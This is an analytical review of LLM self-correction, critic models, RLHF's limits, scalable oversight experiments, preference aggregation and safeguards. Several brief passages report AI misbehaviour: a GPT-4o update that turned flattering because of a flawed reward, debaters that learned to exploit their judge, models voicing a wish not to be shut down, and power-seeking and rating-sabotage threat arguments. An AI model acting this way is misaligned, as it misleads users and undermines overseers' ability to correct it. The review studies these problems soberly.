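The program can then treat the revision as a new draft and repeat the loop, without changing the model's weights. Best-of-n only selects among answers the model writes without feedback, whereas a critique changes the probabilities of what the model writes next. This can make the next answer better or worse.

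Criticism of an answer can come from the user, a separate model, or the generator itself under a different prompt. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) compares models' revisions of flawed answers with and without the user's comment, using a judge to decide whether each revision fixed the issue. On 1,000 natural examples, a large model fixed 70% of the issues without the comment and 89% with it, while a small model fixed 26% without it and 53% with it. The judge saw the comment in both cases, which favours revisions written to satisfy it. Users can also be wrong, and a model may defer to them. *Are You Sure?* (2023) reports that models became less accurate when users challenged their answers.

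Fernandes and colleagues describe two ways to use people's comments without training the model on them. Iterative refinement is the loop above with a person as the critic, repeated until that person is satisfied. A feedback memory stores comments from earlier sessions. For each new request, the program finds similar past requests and adds the comments on them to the prompt. Suppose a parent corrects the year of the moon landing to 1969 and a week later asks for a bedtime story about astronauts. The program can supply the correction before the model writes its first draft, so the parent doesn't have to repeat it. However, the program would also reuse a mistaken comment for every similar request. A system can combine the two methods by storing the comments people make during refinement.

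### A correct comment that changes nothing

A higher score after criticism doesn't show that the generator used the criticism. For example, the comment on the draft that puts the moon landing in 1968 is that the tone is right for a child but the year should be 1969. The revision reads, "In 1968, three brave astronauts flew to the moon in a giant rocket, and two of them went for a walk!" A judge might prefer this revision because it is livelier than the draft, even though it has the same error.

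Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Feedback Friction*, measured how often this happens when the comments are close to ideal. A solver model attempted a question. If it was wrong, GPT-4.1 mini was given the correct answer, and a worked solution where one existed, and wrote a comment. A filter removed the final answer from the comment, and the solver tried again, up to ten attempts in all. The solvers included three Llama models and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with and without extended thinking.

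Accuracy rose quickly over the first two to four rounds, then levelled off below the target, which is the accuracy of a solver that uses all the feedback it receives. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, even the best solvers stayed 15% to 25% below this target. Better comments helped. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama-4-Maverick ended with 96.5% when it received written comments and 85.9% when it was told only that its answer was wrong. But GPQA questions have four options, so a program that crossed off each rejected option would have solved all of them by the fourth attempt. The models often repeated options they had already tried.

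A second model classified why Claude failed the questions it never solved. It attributed 63% to 100% of the failures, depending on the test, to the solver not following sound feedback, and human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample. This category probably includes cases where the solver could not apply the feedback as well as cases where it ignored it. No solver scored above 20% on multiplication in base 16, where a model can redo a step in response to feedback and still get it wrong.

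Jiang and colleagues found no link with the solver's confidence, its familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Sampling 25 answers and discarding any that had already been rejected raised accuracy but left it below the target.

### Training on the revisions

Imitation learning from language feedback uses the same loop during training, so that the finished model needs no comments. Chen, Scheurer and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, tested it on short Python programs:

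1. The model writes programs for a task, and unit tests identify the ones that fail.
2. A person explains what is wrong with a failed program and how to fix it.
3. A second model, the refiner, reads the task, the program and the comment, and writes revisions.
4. The tests run again, and only revisions that pass are kept.
5. The original model trains on pairs of a task and a revised program, without the comment.

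In one example, the program should add up every other number in a list, but it adds up all of them. The refiner corrects it by following the comment's instruction to select every other number before adding. The model then learns to write the corrected program from the task description alone.

If *f* is a comment and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref{}ine}}$ is the refiner, the revisions come from the distribution

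$$q(y_1 \mid x) = \sum_{y_0,\, f} \pi(y_0 \mid x)\, p(f \mid x, y_0)\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref{}ine}}(y_1 \mid x, y_0, f)$$

before the tests filter them. Unlike imitating approved answers, this method can work on tasks where every attempt fails. Chen and colleagues chose training tasks that their 6.1-billion-parameter model, CodeGen-Mono, had failed in all 30 attempts. The refiner, itself a copy of CodeGen-Mono trained on 44 human examples, solved 61% of them. That left 78 programs for the final training.

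| Data used for the final training | Solved in one attempt | Solved within ten attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 59% |
| The dataset's own solutions | 22% | 63% |
| Revisions written by people | 33% | 68% |
| Refiner's revisions, from people's comments | 36% | 68% |
| Comments and revisions by a GPT-3.5 model | 25% | 59% |

The paper's headline result is the rise from 22% to 36%, but the gain over the untrained model is 10 points. With 100 test tasks, the 3-point lead over human revisions is weak evidence of a real difference. Chen and colleagues suggest that the refiner's programs worked better than the dataset's solutions because they were closer to what the model already wrote. They expected the disadvantage of model-written comments to shrink as models improved.

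The method was also applied to summaries, with up to 5,000 human comments. It matched or beat training on human-written summaries, and with best-of-n added, its summaries were about as good as those written by people.

### The dispute of 2023

Self-Refine, by Madaan and colleagues, popularised the version of the loop in which one model drafts, criticises and revises. In one test, a model had to write coherent text using 20 to 30 given concepts, and Self-Refine raised the share of concepts included from 44% to 67%. Papers on other methods reported gains on mathematics and common-sense questions.

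Later that year, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, argued that such gains came from how researchers had set up the comparisons. Two of the methods they examined, RCI and Reflexion, used the correct answer to decide when to stop revising. Without that information, accuracy fell:

| Model and test | First answer | Revision stops once the answer is correct | Two revisions without the correct answer |
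|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, grade-school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, grade-school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

If *A* is the accuracy of the first answers, *s* the share of right answers that revision spoils and *f* the share of wrong answers that it fixes, accuracy after revision is

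$$A' = A(1 - s) + (1 - A)f$$

A stopping rule that uses the correct answer sets *s* to zero, so accuracy can't fall. Without the rule, revision improves accuracy only if *f*/*s* exceeds *A*/(1 − *A*). On the mathematics problems, GPT-3.5 has to fix wrong answers at more than 3.1 times the rate at which it spoils right ones. GPT-4, which starts at 95.5% accuracy, has to fix them at more than 21 times that rate. Revising every answer therefore helps a strong model only if its critic is very reliable.

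The rule can make guessing look like self-correction. The common-sense questions have five options, so a program that replaced each wrong answer with a random untried option, up to twice, would fix half of the errors. That would raise accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

The prompts were also unequal, because Self-Refine's first prompt for the writing task did not clearly ask for *all* the concepts, while the later prompts asked the model to find the missing ones. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, GPT-3.5 included 81.8% of the concepts in its first drafts. Applying Self-Refine's revision steps to those drafts lowered the figure to 75.1%.

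Unequal computation affected evaluations of debate, a related method in which several copies of a model criticise each other's answers. With nine responses per question, debate scored 83.0% on the mathematics test, while taking the most common of nine independent answers scored 88.2%.

These results justify the paper's title for the methods and models it tested, but the harm varied widely. Llama 2 lost more than 25 points in some tests. With the mildest of three review prompts, GPT-4-Turbo lost half a point on each test after two revisions, or one question out of 200. Huang and colleagues also limit their claim to reasoning without outside information. They accept that models can often judge whether an answer is inappropriate or in the wrong style, the kind of judgement Constitutional AI relies on for its revisions. They also cite successful corrections where the comment included the result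 of running code, or information from a search engine or calculator.

### Checks inside a reasoning model

Reasoning models, which developers train largely with verifiable rewards, write out long working before they answer. This working often includes checks that no user or program requested, so a model can draft, criticise and revise within a single response.

*First Try Matters* (2025) examines what eight such models do after they first reach a candidate answer. Most of the further text left the answer unchanged, and it corrected a wrong answer in less than 2% of cases for most settings. This text made up 16.8% to 47.8% of all tokens and raised accuracy by 1.4% to 3.5%. In *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), DeepSeek-R1's checks after an answer corrected only five failures, all formatting errors. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in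 Large Reasoning Models* (2025) treats checks that merely affirm the previous step as overhead to remove.

A correction rate of 2% is only weak evidence against self-checking. If 90% of first answers are right, only 10% of the checks have an error to correct, and fixing 2% of all answers would remove a fifth of the errors. The models also checked more on easy problems than on hard ones, which is stronger evidence because a useful critic would check hard problems more.

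Training with GRPO could produce such idle checks because it gives every token in a correct solution the same credit. A sentence that rechecks a correct answer without changing it therefore becomes more likely, along with the steps that found the answer. This explanation is an inference, and none of the three papers' results depends on it.

Counting changes after the first answer also misses corrections made before it. *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* gives an example from a geometry problem in which the model's working conflicted with an area stated in the question. Before giving any answer, the model detected the conflict, identified its source and changed its approach.

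Some developers train critics by rewarding criticism for its effects, which ordinary training on final answers does only indirectly. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (Kim, Khalifa and colleagues, 2026) describes several examples from 2025. Critique-RL rewards a critic both for telling good answers from bad ones and for the revisions that follow its comments. RLAC trains a critic to propose likely failures, which an outside verifier then checks. CGI trains a critic and a generator together on agent tasks.

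### Active critic or learned habit?

Every self-check is a product of the model's training. It also works as criticism if its content depends on the errors in the draft and the revision depends on that content. Researchers can test the second condition by replacing the self-check with one written for a different answer. If the revision is just as good, the original self-check's content made no difference.

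Before training their refiner, Chen and colleagues tested whether CodeGen-Mono used the content of comments when repairing programs. Within ten attempts, it repaired 13.8% of the difficult programs when given comments on the same task, compared with 4.0% when given comments from other tasks. The model therefore used the comments' content, although it still failed on most tasks.

Kim and colleagues ran a fuller version on creative and practical writing. Their generator and critic both started as Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model. In training, the critic wrote four comments on each draft, and the generator revised the draft once for each comment. A larger model, gpt-oss-120B, scored every sequence of draft, comment and revision. It considered whether the comment identified a real weakness, whether the generator followed it and whether that aspect of the text improved. GRPO then made the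 better comments more probable. The drafts averaged 72.33 out of 100 on the WritingBench test, and revision changed the score as follows:

| Comment supplied for the revision | Gain |
|---|---|
| None, only a request to improve the draft | 0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | 1.01 |
| Trained critic's comment on a different draft | 0.55 |
| gpt-oss-120B's comment on this draft | 1.49 |
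| Trained critic's comment on this draft | 2.78 |

A second attempt with no comment produces about a third of the largest gain, which was 2.78 points. The remaining 1.8 points require the comment written for that particular draft, which is good evidence that the trained critic helped. Without these controls, the experiment would have attributed all 2.78 points to the critic. Most of the gain from the much larger untrained critic could also have come from the second attempt.

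The larger critic may have done worse because its suggestions were harder for the generator to follow. In separate comparisons, Kim and colleagues found that larger critics wrote comments that a judge rated higher, but the same generator did not reliably follow them better. For a martial-arts story, an 8-billion-parameter critic suggested adding a rival and a stronger mentor, and the generator did most of this. A 32-billion-parameter critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, motives, climax and ending. The judge rated this comment higher (9.00 against 8.33 out of 10), but the rating for how well the revision followed the comment was much lower (3.50 against 8.75). Giving the same comment to a larger generator consistently improved both the revision and how closely it followed the comment.

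Kim and colleagues then trained the generator with DPO on pairs in which a judge had preferred the revision to the draft. This generator scored 75.96 without the critic, while the original scored 75.11 after one round of revision with the critic's help at inference. As with Chen and colleagues' programs, training had incorporated the criticism into the policy. Alternating between training the critic and training the generator raised the score to 76.72.

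The checks that reasoning models write to themselves can't be swapped as cleanly. One could put an error into a model's working and see whether the next check finds it, then replace that check with one from another problem and see whether the final answer changes. The study of user feedback comes close to the first half of this test. Its 2,000 synthetic examples were answers that the researchers had deliberately corrupted, and the large model fixed 86.3% of them without being given any comment, against 42.7% for the small one. Large models can therefore find many errors when asked to revise. But planted errors may be easier for a model to notice than its own, because it would have been unlikely to write them.

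### When no test can settle the matter

Unit tests give a model information it did not have. A model that has misread a programming task may approve its own program, but a failed test shows that something is wrong. For a story or an essay, the critic is usually another language model, which may have learned the same mistakes and preferences as the generator. If training rewarded both models for long answers, the critic may ask for more detail and then approve the longer revision.

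Using the same model to produce a critic's training data and to judge its results can also distort the evaluation. *CriticGen* (Du, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) trains a critic to write criteria for a particular answer, then a score, a reason, a suggested change and a rewritten answer. GPT-5 rated 73.17% of the rewrites as better than the original answers and 6.72% as worse, but it had also written the criteria, suggestions and rewrites from which the critic learned. Du and colleagues kept training examples only if Claude and Gemini models agreed with GPT-5's score, which should remove some of GPT-5's individual errors but not those that all three share. Many of the questions came from mathematics datasets with known answers, so counting how many wrong answers became right would have been a more independent test than GPT-5's ratings.

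Kim and colleagues checked their judge in two ways. Claude Opus 4.8 and gpt-oss-120B agreed on 77.9% of the pairs where both picked a winner, although the two models could share errors. Three students then compared texts without knowing which system had written them. By majority vote, they preferred the generator trained on the critic's revisions on 42 of 50 prompts and the original generator on 3. The sample is small, but it provides evidence from human readers that the criticism improved the writing.

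## Which limitations can better methods remove?

Casper and colleagues sort 23 problems with RLHF into two groups. Developers could address the tractable ones by doing RLHF better. The fundamental ones would need a method that is no longer a form of RLHF, so developers must either avoid RLHF or compensate for the problem with other safeguards. (Two passages in the survey are missing a "not" and state that RLHF could fully address the fundamental problems. The closing discussion makes the intended meaning clear.)

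| Part of the process | Tractable | Fundamental |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting feedback | 6 | 4 |
| Modelling the reward | 1 | 4 |
| Optimising the policy | 4 | 2 |
| Training the reward model and policy together | 2 | 0 |

Casper and colleagues call the distinction between tractable and fundamental problems soft, and their reasons for the labels confirm this. They class careless mistakes by annotators as tractable because better working conditions and quality checks reduce them, although nothing can eliminate them. They class a reward model's errors on unfamiliar answers as fundamental because no finite sample covers every possible answer, although better sampling reduces those errors too. Either problem could therefore have received either label. They also call it fundamental that one reward can't represent a diverse society. This doesn't fit their definition, because they add that it is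 a limitation of AI alignment in general, so replacing RLHF with another method would not remove it.

The labels are therefore a poor guide to what developers can achieve. For three of the problems labelled fundamental, evidence since 2023 better indicates how much methods can improve and what they leave unsolved.

### Helping people judge difficult work

Casper and colleagues argue that because human knowledge and intelligence are limited, people can't properly evaluate a system that surpasses them on complex tasks, even with full information and plenty of time. Their evidence comes from much weaker systems. In the studies they cite, evaluators missed over half of the critical errors in model-written summaries and overlooked security holes in code.

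One reply is to help the judges, for example by giving them a critique to read before they rank two answers. Their rankings are still human feedback, so this would count as better RLHF.

OpenAI tested the idea with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that comments on errors in code (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*). Contractors inserted subtle bugs into ChatGPT's answers and described each one. To keep the bugs difficult, they checked that an existing critic missed each one in at least one of three attempts. They then rated several critiques of the altered code. OpenAI trained a reward model on these ratings and used it to train the critic with PPO. Knowing the bug made rating easier, because contractors could check whether a critique had found it.

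The human reviewers came from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each example. CriticGPT still caught many more of the inserted bugs than they did. On ChatGPT's own errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time.

Some reviewers started from a critique that CriticGPT had written, and kept, deleted or added comments. Their critiques covered serious problems much more fully than those of reviewers working alone, but no more fully than CriticGPT's own. CriticGPT's critiques often included nonexistent bugs or trivial complaints. These were less common in the critiques that reviewers had edited, though still more common than in those people wrote without help.

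McAleese and colleagues attribute most of the reviewers' disadvantage to three causes, in order of importance: the reviewers wrote shorter reviews, they didn't know the relevant libraries, and some bugs were very hard to find. Longer reviews and reviewers who know the libraries would address the first two causes, which makes much of the disadvantage tractable by the survey's definition.

McAleese and colleagues also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that an annotator had rated flawless, most of which were not about code. When the critic reported a problem, a second person who saw its critique substantially lowered the rating 24% of the time. Without critiques, a second person lowered the rating of such answers that much only 6% of the time. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers the critic had flagged. If it flagged a quarter of all the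 answers, people would have downgraded 6% of the total, the same as without it. The team did not train a policy on the assisted judgements, which they considered the ideal test but too expensive. They warn that a critic could introduce consistent new biases into the labels and so make the policy worse.

### Which kind of help works?

By 2025, the AI could be the better judge. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from answers by Google's Gemini. The AI searched the web, chose quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence, and the share of runs that agreed served as its confidence. When confidence was 62% or lower, which happened for 280 sentences, the researchers used people's verdicts instead:

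| Source of the verdict | All 1,918 sentences | The 280 uncertain sentences |
|---|---|---|
| People, by majority vote | 80.6% | 71.3% |
| AI | 87.7% | 60.5% |
| AI, with people deciding the uncertain cases | 89.3% | 71.3% |
| The same, with people seeing the AI's evidence | 91.3% | 84.5% |

The effect of the AI's help depended on what people were shown. People who saw the AI's verdict along with its reasoning or its confidence did better when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong. Search results and quotations alone raised people's accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% on sentences the AI had judged correctly, without lowering it on sentences the AI had misjudged. Showing people two opposing AI arguments made no clear difference.

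The last two points of improvement in the table may be partly due to practice, because the researchers collected the assisted verdicts later and earlier participants could return. In a still later round, people without assistance had become more accurate, and combining their verdicts with the AI's gave 90.3%. By then the evidence no longer helped them, and seeing the AI's full output made them less accurate. All these results rely on reference verdicts from careful human raters, so they concern facts that people can establish with enough effort, not work that no person can check.

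Debate is a proposed way to help a weaker judge evaluate a strong model's answers. Two copies of the model argue for opposite answers, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester et al., 2026) reports five experiments with 507 people on little-known scientific and technical developments, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater. About half of the judges started with a false general belief about the topic. Reading a debate raised accuracy on two-option questions from 41.3% to 57.6%. In a comparison group, where one AI adviser argued for an assigned answer, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

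Debate corrected some misconceptions, but 57.6% is still close to guessing, and training labels with that accuracy would be very noisy. The debate group also started lower and had more room to improve. With roughly a hundred people per experiment, the 9-point difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. Carro and colleagues report that the benefit carried over to related questions, but that increase was far from statistically significant.

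Whether a critic helps depends partly on the judge. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used weaker models to judge stronger ones on programming and logic problems with known answers. A critic improved the judgements in three of five pairings, mostly because judges stopped approving wrong answers. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic had no such advantage, and judges tended to summarise its claims without checking them. A single critique gave almost all the benefit, and further rounds of argument added nothing measurable.

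Five pairings of models can't establish a rule for people, but the two conditions suggest when assistance will stop working. A critic can make a hard-to-find error easier to catch by giving a person one claim to check. If the person can't check that claim, they have to trust the critic, as developers do with AI feedback.

### Where a test can replace the judge

Verifiable rewards avoid the problem for tasks such as competition mathematics, because people can trust a comparison with the known answer even if they can't follow the solution. The problem still counts as fundamental under the survey's definition, because a method that takes its reward from a program instead of human judgement is no longer RLHF.

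The check covers only what someone has specified. McAleese and colleagues describe a function that should open files only inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's version checked whether the file's path began with that name. It would pass a test that requests a file from "/home", but it would also open files in a folder called "/safedir-old". CriticGPT detected this flaw. A developer could add a test for it only after someone had thought of it.

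Other tasks have no such check. Elasky and colleagues name creative writing and the design of scientific experiments, where developers still depend heavily on expert labels or ratings by language models. There may be no fact that settles whether a story is good. An experiment's results may eventually show whether its design was good, but getting them is too slow and expensive to reward millions of attempts this way.

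### Pooled comparisons as an election

Better judges don't solve the problem of people who want different things. A standard reward model receives a prompt and an answer, but not the identity of the person who judged it. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such missing information hidden context and work out what a Bradley-Terry model learns without it. Its scores rank answers by their Borda count, a voting rule that scores each candidate by its average success against the others. For *n* answers,

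$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

where *P*(*a* ≻ *b*) is the share of all judgements that prefer *a* to *b*. Where the training loss is lowest, the scores *r* satisfy this condition for every answer:

$$\sum_{b \neq a} \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \sum_{b \neq a} P(a \succ b)$$

The left side is the total success that the model predicts for *a*, and the right side is *a*'s actual total success. An answer with a higher score always has a higher predicted total, so it also has a higher Borda count. The result assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of all pairs, and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

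Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of an assistant for university applicants. Most of its customers come from high-income families and prefer answers that leave out the Pell Grant, which is US aid for low-income students. Training on these preferences therefore teaches the assistant to omit the grant, which slightly benefits most customers but seriously harms those who need it.

A third possible answer makes the effect of the voting rule easier to see. Suppose 60% of users are well off and 40% are poor, and everyone within a group agrees:

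| Answer | Rank among well-off users | Rank among poor users | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merit scholarships only | 1 | 3 | 60% |
| Overview of all aid | 2 | 1 | 70% |
| Pell Grant only | 3 | 2 | 20% |

The overview, a compromise, gets the highest score even though 60% of users prefer the answer about scholarships. This is an exception to Casper and colleagues' statement that "the majority wins" when preferences differ. If well-off users, who prefer the scholarship answer, made up 80% of users, that answer would score 80% and the overview 60%. The outcome also depends on which answers someone chose to compare. Without the answer about the Pell Grant alone, the scholarship answer would win, because much of the overview's score comes from beating the Pell Grant answer.

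Annotators can exploit this. If the well-off users falsely ranked the overview last, the counts would change to 60%, 40% and 50%, and their favourite would win. Switching to another voting rule would not solve the problem in general. Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that, with three or more possible outcomes, every deterministic voting rule other than a dictatorship can be manipulated this way.

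Comparisons don't record how much an answer matters to the person judging it. Poor users would rank answers about a grant the same way whether the grant decided if they could attend university or only saved them a little money. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when comparisons have hidden context, no method can always recover even the order of answers by average benefit, however many comparisons it has. Some methods can do so in special cases, for example if each answer's value varies between people independently and in the same way. More data of the same kind therefore won't solve the problem, but recording who made each judgment, or how strongly they felt, might.

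### How much do populations disagree?

Overall agreement rates don't show whether labelers disagree because they make mistakes or because they have different preferences. OpenAI's labelers agreed on about 73% of comparisons. Individual mistakes alone could explain that rate, but so could two equal groups of labelers who never made mistakes and disagreed with each other on 54% of comparisons. To distinguish these cases, a developer needs to know who made each judgement or ask the same people twice.

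Casper and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Bıyık and Sadigh that found distinct clusters in human feedback. Siththaranjan and colleagues measured a related conflict in Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset, where some workers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. They trained a reward model that returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each answer, in place of one score, and predicts that *a* beats *b* with probability

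$$P(a \succ b) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_a - \mu_b}{\sqrt{\sigma_a^2 + \sigma_b^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The text of the answers explained 89% of the variation in estimated value when the model learned from helpfulness judgements alone, and 77% for harmlessness alone. When it learned from both without knowing which was which, the figure fell to 53%. These workers differed in their instructions, so the result doesn't show how much social groups disagree. It does show that a model can detect a hidden division in its training data.

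### Keeping more than one reward

A developer can use the estimated spread to avoid answers that some judges would strongly dislike. Siththaranjan and colleagues tested this on jailbreaks, prompts written to trick a model into giving harmful help. They counted how often each reward model preferred the harmful answer to a safe one:

| Reward model, trained on both kinds of judgement | Harmful answer preferred | Accuracy on helpfulness |
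|---|---|---|
| One score per answer | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution over fixed score levels, average used | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| The same, near-worst score used | 13.4% | 66.2% |

The near-worst score is the level that only 1% of the estimated distribution falls below. The improvement came from using this cautious score, as estimating a distribution didn't help by itself. Caution is also a drawback when people legitimately differ. An answer about the Pell Grant that most users find useless would get a low near-worst score, even if it were essential to the rest.

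Other methods learn a separate reward for each objective, model individual annotators, or adapt the system to each user. Ziems and colleagues describe products and prototypes that remember a user's preferences or draw on knowledge from the user's community. Adapting to each user could remove the conflict between the university applicants entirely, because the assistant could ask about family income and mention the grant only to those who might qualify.

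Personalisation works when one user's answer doesn't affect other people, but many answers do. Ziems and colleagues give the example of a model that takes notes for a doctor, where the patient has an interest in the notes but never uses the system. Adapting the model to the doctor gives the patient no say. If a user wants help writing a defamatory article and its subject would object, the developer can't satisfy both by giving them different assistants. The developer needs a rule for whose preference counts, and people also disagree about which rule to use.

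Casper and colleagues compare this with democracy, which also fails to satisfy everyone but tends to produce more acceptable results than the alternatives. The comparison shifts attention from finding the correct reward to giving the people affected a fair part in choosing it. Annotators' rankings can't provide that fairness, because annotators usually don't choose the criteria. According to Ziems and colleagues, project managers and clients often decide which values annotators should apply.

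### When correct rewards teach the wrong lesson

A policy can also fail even when every reward in training was correct. If two rules of behaviour lead to the same answers on all the training prompts, they earn the same reward, so the reward does not determine which one the policy learns. The difference appears only when users send a prompt on which the rules lead to different answers.

Researchers have shown in simple games that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its reward is correct. In work cited in a survey by Casper and colleagues, Lauro Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay at the far end of a level. When they moved the coin, the agent often ran past it to the end. The reward had always been for the coin, but running to the end had earned just as much during training. For RLHF, the survey gives a hypothetical example in which a system learns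 to pursue the mechanism that delivers its reward instead of the intended goal.

Better sampling can expose many such failures before release. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 distinguishes the intended rule from the wrong one. With 31,000 random training prompts, as InstructGPT had, there is a 73% chance that none of them does. A service that answers a million requests would receive about ten such prompts. If developers suspect the wrong rule, they can write prompts that test for it, as Langosco and colleagues did by moving the coin. They can't do this for a confusion nobody has imagined, which is why Casper and colleagues call the problem fundamental, though they also call the case marginal. The same limit applies to any system trained on examples, with or without human feedback.

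Much of the recent evidence of models behaving badly doesn't test this claim, because the rewards were flawed. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o in 2025 describes a reward signal that favoured flattery. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment by Wells and colleagues in which debaters trained with reinforcement learning learned to exploit the judge. Jailbreaks are also ambiguous evidence. In the experiment by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer higher a quarter of the time, so a policy that gave such answers might have correctly learned what was rewarded.

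Reasoning models offer a clearer example because their rewards come largely from programs. *First Try Matters* reported in 2025 that these models recheck easy problems more than hard ones, a bad habit they may have learned from correct rewards. But the study didn't isolate the cause, and producing unnecessary text is much less serious than pursuing a harmful goal.

### The argument about power

Casper and colleagues also list a tendency to seek power as fundamental, arguing that power is useful for almost any goal. Suppose an agent chooses between a door that leads to one outcome and a door that leads to three. If the four rewards are assigned at random, the best outcome is behind the second door 75% of the time. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more general results in which the best policy for most reward functions keeps more options open.

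The argument concerns optimal policies and a wide range of possible rewards. Developers train a policy on one particular reward, which may penalise the behaviour in question, and the resulting policy is not optimal. In basic RLHF, the task also ends after one answer, so the policy gains no reward from keeping options for later. The argument applies more directly to agents that act over many steps and can acquire access or resources.

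The survey's examples for language models are weaker than the word "power" suggests. One is a prediction that a chatbot would have an incentive to steer people away from difficult topics. The other is sycophancy. Researchers have observed it, but a preference for agreeable answers explains it without any drive for influence. The survey also mentions models that expressed a wish not to be shut down. A model can write such a sentence because similar ones appear in its training text, so the sentence is only indirect evidence of what the model would do. Jain and colleagues still treated deliberate sabotage of the rating process as something future systems might become capable of, and gave it as a reason to keep people involved in oversight.

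### Safeguards with different weaknesses

Since no single method removes these problems, Casper and colleagues recommend combining several safeguards that fail in different ways. Developers can train against hostile prompts, detect unusual inputs, have outsiders test the model, and study its internal workings. Two checks that each miss 10% of dangerous answers together miss 1% if their errors are independent, but 5.5% if their errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the correlated case, the second check catches less than half of the dangerous answers the first misses.

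The fact-checking experiment is a small-scale working example. People were less accurate than the AI overall, but their accuracy fell less on the sentences where the AI was uncertain, so using both was more accurate than using either alone. Carro and colleagues found less benefit from adding similar judges. Panels of three to seven language models were not significantly more accurate as a group, whereas weighted voting among people raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Shared errors could explain the difference, though the panels also differed in other ways.

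The user trial of the flattering version of GPT-4o had the same flaw as the new reward, since both favored responses that users approved of. OpenAI gave the trial more weight than the doubts of its expert testers, which were more independent of the reward. Casper and colleagues anticipate part of this difficulty. They argue that many of RLHF's problems are common to machine learning in general, so safeguards built with the same techniques may share them.

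### What developers disclose

The survey's other remedy is disclosure, to the public or, where publication could help people misuse the technology, to auditors. Casper and colleagues ask developers to report:

- how they chose and trained the human evaluators, which examples they showed them, what kind of feedback they collected and how consistent it was
- how they fitted the reward model, how they treated disagreement and how they tested the result
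- how they tested the policy, including for dangerous abilities such as deceiving people
- what auditors found, which failures they expect, and how they will monitor and correct the model after release.

Developers have published much of this, though unevenly. OpenAI's InstructGPT paper covers most of the questions about evaluators, including the screening test and agreement rates. The CriticGPT paper, by McAleese and colleagues, describes the contractors' experience and working time but gives model sizes only as fractions of the computation used to pretrain GPT-4, which is enough to follow the experiment but not to reproduce it.

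The Allen Institute for AI disclosed the most among the developers discussed here, describing in detail the prompts and rewards behind Olmo 3. But a list of questions about how a company recruited its annotators is of little use for understanding a pipeline in which no person judged individual answers, as was the case for Olmo's preference pairs. For AI feedback, the equivalent details are which model judged the answers, what instructions it received, and how often it agreed with people on the same task.

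The timing of disclosure also matters. OpenAI disclosed GPT-4o's new approval signal and the lack of a sycophancy test only after it had withdrawn the update. Casper and colleagues noted a similar pattern in 2023, when the US Federal Trade Commission asked OpenAI questions like theirs in response to problems with ChatGPT. An auditor who knew both facts about GPT-4o before its release could have asked whether the new signal made the model more sycophantic.
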